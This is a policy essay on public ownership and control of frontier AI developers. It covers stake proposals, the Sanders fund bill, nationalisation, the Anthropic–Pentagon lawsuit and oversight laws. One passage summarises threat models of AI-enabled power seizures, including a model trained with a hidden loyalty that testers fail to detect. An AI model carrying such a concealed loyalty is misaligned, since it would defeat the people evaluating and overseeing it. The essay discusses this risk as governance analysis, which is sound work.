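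The nursing homes and reactors in these studies face almost no pressure to race their rivals. Nursing homes may compete for patients, but they gain little by being the first to offer a new kind of care, and a reactor can shut for repairs without permanently losing its place in the industry. A frontier AI developer that stops for two months may never catch up. These studies therefore offer some evidence about the effects of the profit motive and weak oversight, but very little about how owners of any kind behave when they race each other.

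Hausman also expects the owner of a plant that is about to close to skip some repairs, because the owner has few future profits left to protect. This caution may apply to AI more directly than her main result. A developer that is running out of money or losing its place at the frontier would have similarly little reason to be careful, so regulators may need to inspect failing developers more closely than successful ones.

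## What forms of public ownership have been proposed?

Proposals for public ownership of frontier AI range from a small gift of shares to an international monopoly on building the most capable models. Their backers want a share of AI's profits for the public, a public say over dangerous decisions, or both. A public equity stake (shares in a private company held by the state or a public fund) can give the public a share of the profits without a say over those decisions. The table starts with the proposals that transfer the least control over private developers.

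| Proposal | Public's share of the profits | Who would decide whether to release a model | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI gives the government shares | 5% | The company, as now | Early talks in July, no announced deal |
| Senator Sanders's bill | 50% | Boards on which public representatives could hold many of the seats | Introduced in June, little support |
| Partnership of allied governments and developers | Depends on the terms | Governments and companies together | A proposal on paper |
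| The state takes over developers that fail financially | Up to 100%, after the failure | The state | An idea without a bill |
| Nationalisation of healthy developers | 100% | The state | An idea without a bill |
| Public bodies build their own models | None from private developers | The public body, but only for its own models | Blueprints, and some models well behind the frontier |

### Small stakes with little control

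OpenAI proposed giving the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (The Next Web, 2026). The $42.6 billion figure assumes that the company is worth $852 billion. Sam Altman first raised the idea with the Trump administration in 2025, according to *US Govt Could Own Part of OpenAI Soon* (ProPakistani, 2026). He would also like every other leading AI company to give up 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

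Divided equally, $42.6 billion comes to about $125 for each American. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value each year would give each person about $6 a year.

The stake would barely change who makes safety decisions at OpenAI, since only the OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors. But Axios, in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), points out that the government would gain a financial interest in whether OpenAI may release a model. The White House was already deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a 5% owner would gain $250 million on average while society lost $35 billion. A government that counted the harm to its citizens would give the $250 million little weight, but the stake might have more influence on a president who wanted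 credit for a rising share price.

Some investors doubt that the offer is really meant to share wealth. One who holds shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

Trump endorsed the general idea on 5 June 2026. He told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners in the AI revolution, which "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributes his interest to profit, not populism.

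Trump's cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) cites reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned body that invests on the public's behalf. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A national fund would hold all the shares, so a later government could start using any votes attached to them. If millions of children's accounts held the shares instead, the state would probably have no lasting influence over the companies.

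Neither plan has a clear legal basis. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who notes that an executive order can't create such a fund. A deal with the AI developers would probably need an act of Congress too.

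Neither OpenAI nor the White House appears to have announced an agreement since July. The government has kept buying into other companies, and by 1 December it owned stakes in 41, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026). The next may be Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Primack (2026) reports in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that White House officials have said Trump's comments about a stake there "should be taken seriously".

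### What the Intel stake suggests

The U.S. government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is the closest precedent. In August 2025, the government acquired 433 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. Much of this money was grants Intel was already due to receive (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the shares would carry no voting or governance rights, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

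Board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, quoted by Primack, suggest that Intel had little choice. According to the papers, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's chief financial officer against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and the officer was also told that refusing would "have consequences". If the papers are accurate, the government already had a great deal of power over Intel through its grants and its influence on customers, and it got the shares because of that power.

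Klaassen describes the government's new holdings as "bids for control". The Intel terms don't support this description if control means voting power, but a company that has given in once may be more receptive to the next request. Such pressure could serve any purpose, including safety. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are considering how to use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election.

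### Senator Sanders's 50% tax

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in new shares, giving the public half of each. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Sanders that the public should own part of the AI companies but that he couldn't support 50%. Sanders dismissed a voluntary 5% offer as an attempt to buy off the public, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026).

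The Senate's text of the bill applies to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. Anthropic took in 166 times that amount in the first nine months of 2026. Because the threshold is based on sales rather than danger, a small company with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt.

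A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the Treasury, in the same mix of share classes. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

The tax would also apply whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff. If a company sold $10 billion of new shares to investors, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free. The fund would then own half of the new money, and existing private shareholders would lose about $5 billion in value. Selling shares would become a very expensive way to pay for computing. This might slow the American developers, but it would also push them towards borrowing, and heavy fixed payments seem to have made care worse at indebted nursing homes.

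Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google DeepMind would have to leave Alphabet, and xAI would have to leave SpaceX. The bill also bars companies outside the AI industry from owning an AI company. Read literally, this ban could force Amazon to give up its shares in Anthropic unless it first split off its own AI business.

The bill would also bar AI companies from sharing directors with organisations that aren't AI companies. Vas Narasimhan would have to leave either Anthropic's board or his job at Novartis, and OpenAI directors who also sit on the OpenAI Foundation's board would have to choose between the two. Separating those boards would fix one of the main weaknesses in the Foundation's oversight, though the bill doesn't mention the Foundation.

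### The commission and its instructions

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than four could belong to one party, and only one would need experience with AI. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or take jobs at them for five years after leaving.

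The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would place as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed. The bill would let these directors pursue the five goals even at shareholders' expense, and would protect them from lawsuits for doing so.

These instructions are stronger than those of a public benefit corporation but weaker than OpenAI's agreement with California, which requires directors to ignore returns when they make safety decisions. The bill doesn't rank the five goals, so a representative might vote to delay a dangerous model to protect public safety, or to release it because a delay would leave a competitor dominant and workers without jobs.

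### What could half the votes block?

Sanders's office promises in a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that the commission would use its votes to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Its power to do so would depend on the kind of decision. The table applies Delaware's usual rules to a company with one class of shares and no special arrangements, where the fund holds exactly half the votes.

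| Decision | Who normally decides | What the fund could do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merge with another company or change the charter | The board proposes it, then more than half of all votes must approve | Block it, but not force it through |
| Elect directors | The candidates with the most votes win | Win if some other shareholders don't vote; tie if all of them oppose it |
| Remove a director | More than half of all votes | Block it, but not force it through |
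| Release a model or skip a safety test | The board or the managers | Nothing, except through directors it has helped to elect |
| Order computing power or borrow money | The board or the managers | Nothing, except through directors it has helped to elect |

Shareholders don't vote on the decisions that matter most for safety, so the fund would have to influence those decisions through the board. In nearly every shareholder vote, some shareholders don't take part, so the fund could probably elect every director at an ordinary listed company. It would then control the company, although Sanders's office talks mainly about blocking bad decisions and pushing for better ones.

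Under the bill, founders with special voting shares would lose their majorities, because the fund would receive half of those shares too. At Anthropic, the fund would get a duplicate of the co-founders' Class F share and of the Class T share held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which guards the company's mission. If each pair of shares split its votes evenly, the founders' votes would fall to about 25%, and the trust would need the commission's agreement to elect any director. In a deadlock, current directors would normally stay in office.

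Another clause bars the commission from using its votes at competing AI companies to coordinate how they compete. Release dates are a large part of this competition, so a joint delay would probably break the rule. But a shareholder with half of the votes at every American developer would be unusually well placed to slow them all down together. In Gan's model, this achieves much more than restraint by one developer. The clause protects customers from a state-run cartel, but it means that legislation or a regulator would have to set any common pace.

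### Could the fund pay $1,000 a year?

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Five per cent of this is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 343 million Americans. But the bill doesn't guarantee them this payment. It authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, and Congress could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

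The harder problem is raising the cash. The fund may not make payments that require it to sell shares, so it would depend on dividends from the companies unless the commission chose to sell some shares. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

Some companies couldn't pay anything yet. A company worth $1 trillion would have to distribute $50 billion a year to contribute its part, and Anthropic made an operating loss over the first nine months of 2026. When reporters asked Sanders about unprofitable companies, he answered, "We will see what happens", according to Munis. He added that Americans couldn't lose money on shares they hadn't paid for.

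The fund's value is also uncertain, because investors might pay less for shares in companies whose directors can put other goals ahead of returns. If share prices fell by 30%, the payment would fall to about $715. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, claims that the companies would bear any losses. The Treasury wouldn't lose money it had invested, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and households that relied on the payment would receive less.

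The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced it, and The Next Web reports that he didn't expect it to pass. David Sacks, who previously led the White House's AI policy, called it "straight up confiscation of property". If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Full public control

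Some people think a half share is too little. The journalist Spencer Ackerman has argued for nationalising AI companies. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, expects full nationalisation whether or not the Sanders bill passes.

Nationalisation would let the government stop a training run or delay a release without persuading other shareholders. If it took over every leading American developer, it could also merge their teams and end the race among them, but if it took over only one, the others would keep racing. Rivalry with China would remain in either case.

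Nationalizing Anthropic and OpenAI would be expensive because the US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at its offering price, and buying both companies would cost around $2.25 trillion, or nearly a third of a year's federal spending. A president probably couldn't do this alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

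A takeover would be much cheaper if a developer had run out of money. In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) discussed public takeovers of AI labs that fail financially. General Motors is one precedent from another industry. The government received about 61% of the carmaker when it went bankrupt in 2009, and sold its last shares in 2013.

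But a takeover after a failure might come too late for safety, because the government would have no control during the risky period when the developer was running out of money. The financially healthiest developers, which probably have the most capable models, would stay privately owned. The Sanders fund couldn't pay for a rescue either, because the bill forbids using the fund's money to help insolvent AI companies.

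Researchers have also proposed that allied governments and private companies develop frontier AI in partnership. Governments could contribute money, electricity and protection against spies, and companies could contribute staff and technology. The partnership would reduce rivalry only if its members gave up their separate frontier projects. Its effect on safety would depend mainly on whether the governments could block a training run or only advise against it.

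### Public bodies that build their own models

Governments could also leave private developers alone and build a public alternative. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that about two dozen countries jointly fund. Researchers at a public AI lab would not have to sell anything, so they could study a dangerous model for months without releasing it. Universities and regulators could examine the lab's methods in far more detail than companies usually allow.

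The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimated in 2025 that a European version would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years, or roughly $12–14 billion a year. That is many times CERN's budget, but Anthropic's contracts alone require it to spend about $70.7 billion in a single year, mostly on computing. Some of that computing serves customers, so the gap in training budgets is smaller than these totals suggest. Still, a laboratory with less than a fifth of one developer's spending would find it very hard to stay at the frontier.

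Public models already exist on a smaller scale. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It was well behind the best commercial models, but its developers published their training data and methods. A public model like this can be useful to researchers, schools and government offices without being among the most capable.

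A public laboratory at the frontier could make the AI race more dangerous, as adding a team usually does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which researchers proposed in 2023, would avoid this by being the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else. The race would end mainly because of this ban, which would require the kind of international agreement that governments have so far failed to reach.

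### Sharing wealth and controlling risk

A public fund can pay large dividends without having voting rights in AI companies, and regulators can stop a release even if the government owns no shares. Many of these proposals nevertheless treat money and control as a single benefit. Anthropic, for example, has suggested a sovereign wealth fund that would both "shape the sector's behavior" and spread AI's profits more widely. The Sanders bill quotes Anthropic's wording with approval.

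The government can collect money from AI companies without owning shares in them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, doubts that it should own stakes, because Americans already benefit through taxes, jobs and their own investments (Fortune, 2026). The federal tax on company profits is 21%, so the government already has a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than a 5% stake would give it. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wants the government to tax the companies instead. One argument for shares is that they can become valuable years before a company reports a profit, and a tax on profits would miss that gain.

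Money from either source gives the public a reason to want fast growth. If the Sanders fund paid each American $1,020 a year and a six-month halt to training lowered the value of AI shares by 20%, the payment would fall by about $200 a person, or $800 for a family of four. Voters would notice this loss at once but would not see a catastrophe that the halt prevented. The commissioners could still vote for the halt, but the members of Congress who supply the lists of candidates might hear many complaints.

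The Alaska Permanent Fund, which Sanders cites as a model, invests the state's oil money in a wide range of assets. An AI fund could do the same by gradually selling its AI shares and diversifying. Its financial interest would then be closer to the public's, because it would gain less from any single developer's growth and lose more from a disaster that damaged the whole economy. However, it would also give up the votes that come with the AI shares.

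A government can also have control without a share of the profits. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters, but pays no dividend. A similar share in an AI developer could let a public body block the release of a dangerous model, and the body would earn nothing from allowing the release.

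## How can government control fail?

If a public body can block a dangerous AI model, its officials can also misuse that power. Governments have punished critics, hidden accidents and raced each other to build weapons, all without pressure from shareholders. Some objections to government control apply only if the state runs the leading AI project, while others apply even if it only owns shares in an AI company or is a large customer of one.

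### Seizing power with the only frontier project

People who seize power illegally normally need many soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse or warn others. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work instead. Suppose a plot needs 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is below 1%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that it stays secret is about 90%.

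Forethought describes several ways government control could fail. A head of government could order the army's AI systems to obey him personally. Someone involved in training a model could give it a hidden loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group could keep for itself the models that are best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

Government control could fail more easily if there were only one frontier project. Forethought researchers tentatively concluded that Western countries should not merge their projects, mainly because doing so would concentrate power. Today, rival companies have models of similar strength, and the government can investigate any of them. A merged state project would have no equally capable rival at home, and the government would have to investigate itself. David Sacks, the former White House adviser who opposed the Sanders bill, has warned against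 what he calls "Central Government AI".

Leaving AI in private hands doesn't remove the danger, because a chief executive could use the same methods. Chesterman (2025) argues in *Silicon Sovereigns* that AI is already shifting power from governments to companies. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which once controlled half of global trade and had its own army.

A state project could also divide control. It could require several institutions to approve each use of the strongest models, let outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties, and give Congress and the courts access to models as capable as the president's. But these rules would need to be in place before the project gained a large lead, because its leaders might be able to ignore them afterwards.

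### What Anthropic refused

In 2026 the US government tried to force Anthropic, a developer it didn't own, to change its terms. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the contract allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't see how the department used the model.

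In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

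Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. The department formally designated Anthropic in early March and gave its offices up to 180 days to remove Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The table draws on Lin's order, the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

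| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law the department used | A defence procurement law with a narrow definition of supply chain risk | A 2018 law with a broader definition |
| Early ruling | Suspended the government's measures in March | Left the designation in force in April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, on 27 August | For the department, by two votes to one, on 25 September |
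| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one before the penalties | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |

Lin found that the government's whole justification rested on a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic had no secret way into Claude once the military had installed it. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Lin concluded that they wanted to make an example of a critic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

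In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier's motives don't matter under the 2018 law, which covers the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended. Anthropic can't switch off a Claude model that the military already has, but it decides how each new version behaves, and the military can't use old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate, deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for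 a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported the opposite reading.

The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The two courts do disagree about why the government acted. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

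### Should a supplier set limits on military AI?

The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

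The department also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive, after a sensitive operation abroad, questioned a contractor's use of Claude in it. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Emil Michael, a senior official, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

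The principle is strong, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that may forbid the use of its model for mass surveillance could also forbid its use in defending an ally. But it only justifies choosing another supplier, not stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Anthropic's lawyer made the same point in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

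The dispute suggests that a private company's refusal is a weak check on the state. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and competitors signed deals with the department. If the government wants to use AI for mass surveillance, it can probably use another company's model. A law against both uses would protect people better than one company's contract, because it would bind the government whichever model it bought.

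Anthropic's refusal still brought the argument into the open and forced the government to defend itself in court. Anthropic had warned of lost contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but it was rich enough to fight. A smaller company that sold mainly to the government might have given in. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the Washington ruling creates uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

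The strongest argument against nationalisation from this dispute is that state ownership of Anthropic would probably have made the outcome worse for anyone worried about these uses. The head of a state laboratory who refused Hegseth's demand could have been fired the same day, and there would have been no independent company to sue the government.

### When the owner is also the regulator

A state that owns part of a developer still has to regulate it, and the two roles can conflict. Similarly, in 1954 Congress told the US Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. A frank warning about reactors could undermine the industry the commission was supposed to build up.

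A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. A mid-1960s update for larger reactors raised the figure to as many as 45,000, but the commission didn't publish the update until 1973. By then, public hearings had also revealed its own experts' doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to another agency.

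Owning shares in AI companies would give the government a financial conflict of interest in addition to this political one. If the government accepted the 5% stake that OpenAI offered, a safety order that lowered the company's value by 10% would cost the government about $4.3 billion. A 10% fall across the industry would cost the Sanders fund $700 billion.

Supporters of public ownership can reply that Congress solved the problem by separating the two jobs, and that a public AI fund could likewise be independent of the safety regulator. Separation removes one reason for a regulator to be lenient, but not all of them. The fund and the regulator might still answer to the same president. Critics, including Barack Obama as a presidential candidate in 2007, also accused the new nuclear regulator of regulatory capture, which means serving the industry it oversees.

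### Secret programmes that harmed the public

Governments have sometimes exposed their own citizens to great danger and kept it secret. In December 1949 the Hanford site in Washington State, which made plutonium for American nuclear weapons, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment. The accident at Three Mile Island released fewer than 30. People living downwind of Hanford learned of the experiment only in 1986, when the government published thousands of pages of records. Fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada did much more damage. US government scientists have estimated that it would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer.

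The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug organisation, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, part of the same weapons effort, accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

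Secrecy makes accidents more likely because outsiders can't point out mistakes, and it makes them deadlier because victims don't know what has happened to them. When anthrax leaked from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, people downwind could have taken antibiotics earlier if someone had warned them. A state AI project would also have strong reasons for secrecy, since rivals might learn from its failures as well as its successes.

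These cases don't prove that public ownership makes dangerous work riskier, because private companies ran no comparable weapons programmes whose accident rates we could compare. General Electric was operating Hanford under a government contract during the 1949 release, so private operation didn't prevent it. A state can also protect models from theft by foreign spies better than most companies can, and some secrecy is sensible, such as withholding instructions for making a pathogen with an AI model. But independent inspectors with security clearances can report a project's accidents to the legislature without making its methods public.

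### Would states race harder than companies?

Nationalisation could end the race between American developers but make the race with China worse. A company that loses a race loses money and influence, whereas a government may fear that losing would endanger the whole country. A government may also misjudge its rivals, because each side hides its work. Former Soviet officials have said they assumed the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, although President Nixon had ended it in 1969.

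State projects can also outlive the reason for starting them. The United States began the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, out of fear that Germany would build one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was far from having a bomb, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. The American stockpile later grew to more than 31,000 warheads.

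In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between AI teams, having fewer teams helps, but greater hostility between them can cancel most or all of the benefit. For example, five companies with moderate enmity (0.5) might be replaced by two state projects that each think a win for the other would be as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). The chance of disaster then falls from 60% to 50% if nobody knows how capable any team is, but stays at 67% if every team knows all the capabilities.

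The best reply is that states can make agreements that companies can't. Treaties and unilateral cuts have reduced the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. A government can let foreign inspectors into its laboratories and punish companies that break an agreement, while a private developer has no authority over its competitors.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that a partnership between allied governments and companies would be less adversarial and less prone to misuse than a purely national project. It would start with a pilot, gradually absorb other projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join partly to get advanced chips, but countries denied those chips could see this as hostile long before any agreement. Belfield also acknowledges that building such institutions could take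 years or decades, which may be too slow if AI keeps advancing at its current pace.

### Can officials pick the right companies?

Adam Thierer objects to state ownership on economic grounds in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls markets a "discovery process", in which companies try different ideas and customers reveal which ones work. If the state owned AI companies, officials would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and he expects political judgement to replace experiment. He makes this argument against both full state ownership and government shareholdings, which he calls "soft" nationalisation.

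In the libertarian magazine Reason, Katherine Mangu-Ward writes that officials can't know which companies will matter. In the 2010s many people thought Facebook was so powerful that the government should treat it as a public utility. But the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Regulating Facebook as a utility, she argues, might have made its dominance permanent.

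Her example is weaker than it looks, because many teenagers moved to Instagram, which belongs to the same company, and that company remained very powerful. The discovery process also works best for qualities that customers can see, and they mostly can't see how carefully a developer guards against rare catastrophes.

Governments may also lack the necessary people. Chesterman reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs now go into industry, up from roughly 20% two decades ago. A government could take over a developer's computers and models, but it couldn't force the researchers to stay. In 2023, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave was enough to defeat the company's board. The United States attracted outstanding scientists to the Manhattan Project, but it did so during a world war and didn't have to compete with employers offering valuable shares.

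If state ownership did slow innovation, people would wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. Those who think AI is advancing too fast might accept that delay. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, so his argument counts against the strong claim that someone else should control private developers, but not against the weak claim that they need outside checks.

### Checks that bind a state but not a company

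Defenders of public control reply to all these objections that democracies can restrain their governments in many ways that don't apply to companies.

| Check | What it can do to a state project | Does it apply to a private developer? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elections | Replace the people in charge | No | Voters may not know what a secret project is doing |
| Constitutional rights | Stop officials from punishing critics or acting without a fair process | Mostly not | Courts often defer to the government on national security |
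| Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies | Investigate an agency and report to Congress | No | A president may dismiss them |
| Public records laws | Let citizens demand documents | Only for documents that the government holds | Agencies can withhold classified records |

In the Anthropic case, Lin could rule against the government because the First Amendment stops officials from punishing a company for its opinions. If Amazon had stopped selling Anthropic computing power because Amodei had criticised Amazon, Anthropic might have sued for breach of contract but would have had no constitutional claim. The lawsuit also made the government disclose its reasons and months of emails. OpenAI, by contrast, hasn't disclosed when its safety committee delayed models or for how long.

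These checks can still fail when they are most needed. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judges would probably defer at least as much to a president who said that a frontier AI project was vital to national defence. Most of the project's records would be classified, so voters and journalists would know less about it than about a city water utility.

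## Which forms of oversight are needed whoever owns the developer?

Most laws that restrain a frontier company would restrain a nonprofit in the same way, but few would automatically bind a federal AI project. States generally can't regulate federal agencies, and people can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. Congress would therefore have to write equivalent checks into any law that created such a project.

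| Instrument | Worry it mainly addresses | Who can enforce it | Would it bind a nonprofit? | Would it bind a state project? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laws on safety plans and incident reports | Unaccountable power | State attorneys general | Yes, if it is large enough | Not a federal one |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Profit motive, unaccountable power | The European Commission | Yes | Yes, except for purely military or security uses |
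| Approval before training or release | Profit motive; also rivalry, if one rule covers everyone | A regulator | Yes | Only if the law includes it |
| Consumer protection and nuisance suits | Profit motive | Attorneys general and some private groups | Yes | Mostly not |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Profit motive | Victims, courts and regulators | Yes, but it may have less money to pay with | Only where the government accepts liability |
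| Board safety committee | Profit motive | Shareholders, through the courts | Only if nonprofit law changes too | No |
| Outside evaluators inside the developer | Unaccountable power | A regulator, or nobody if access is voluntary | Yes | Yes, if they have security clearance |
| Whistleblower protection | Unaccountable power | Employees, through the courts | Yes | Partly, because secrecy laws limit whom they can tell |
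| Antitrust permission to cooperate | Rivalry | Nobody, because it is a permission and not a duty | Yes, it could use it | States need treaties instead |

### Duties already in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. It has the strictest requirements for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 12 minutes during the first nine months of 2026.

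SB 53 also lets each company decide how much safety is enough. A developer can weaken its plan as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The law was already in force in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and it did nothing to prevent this.

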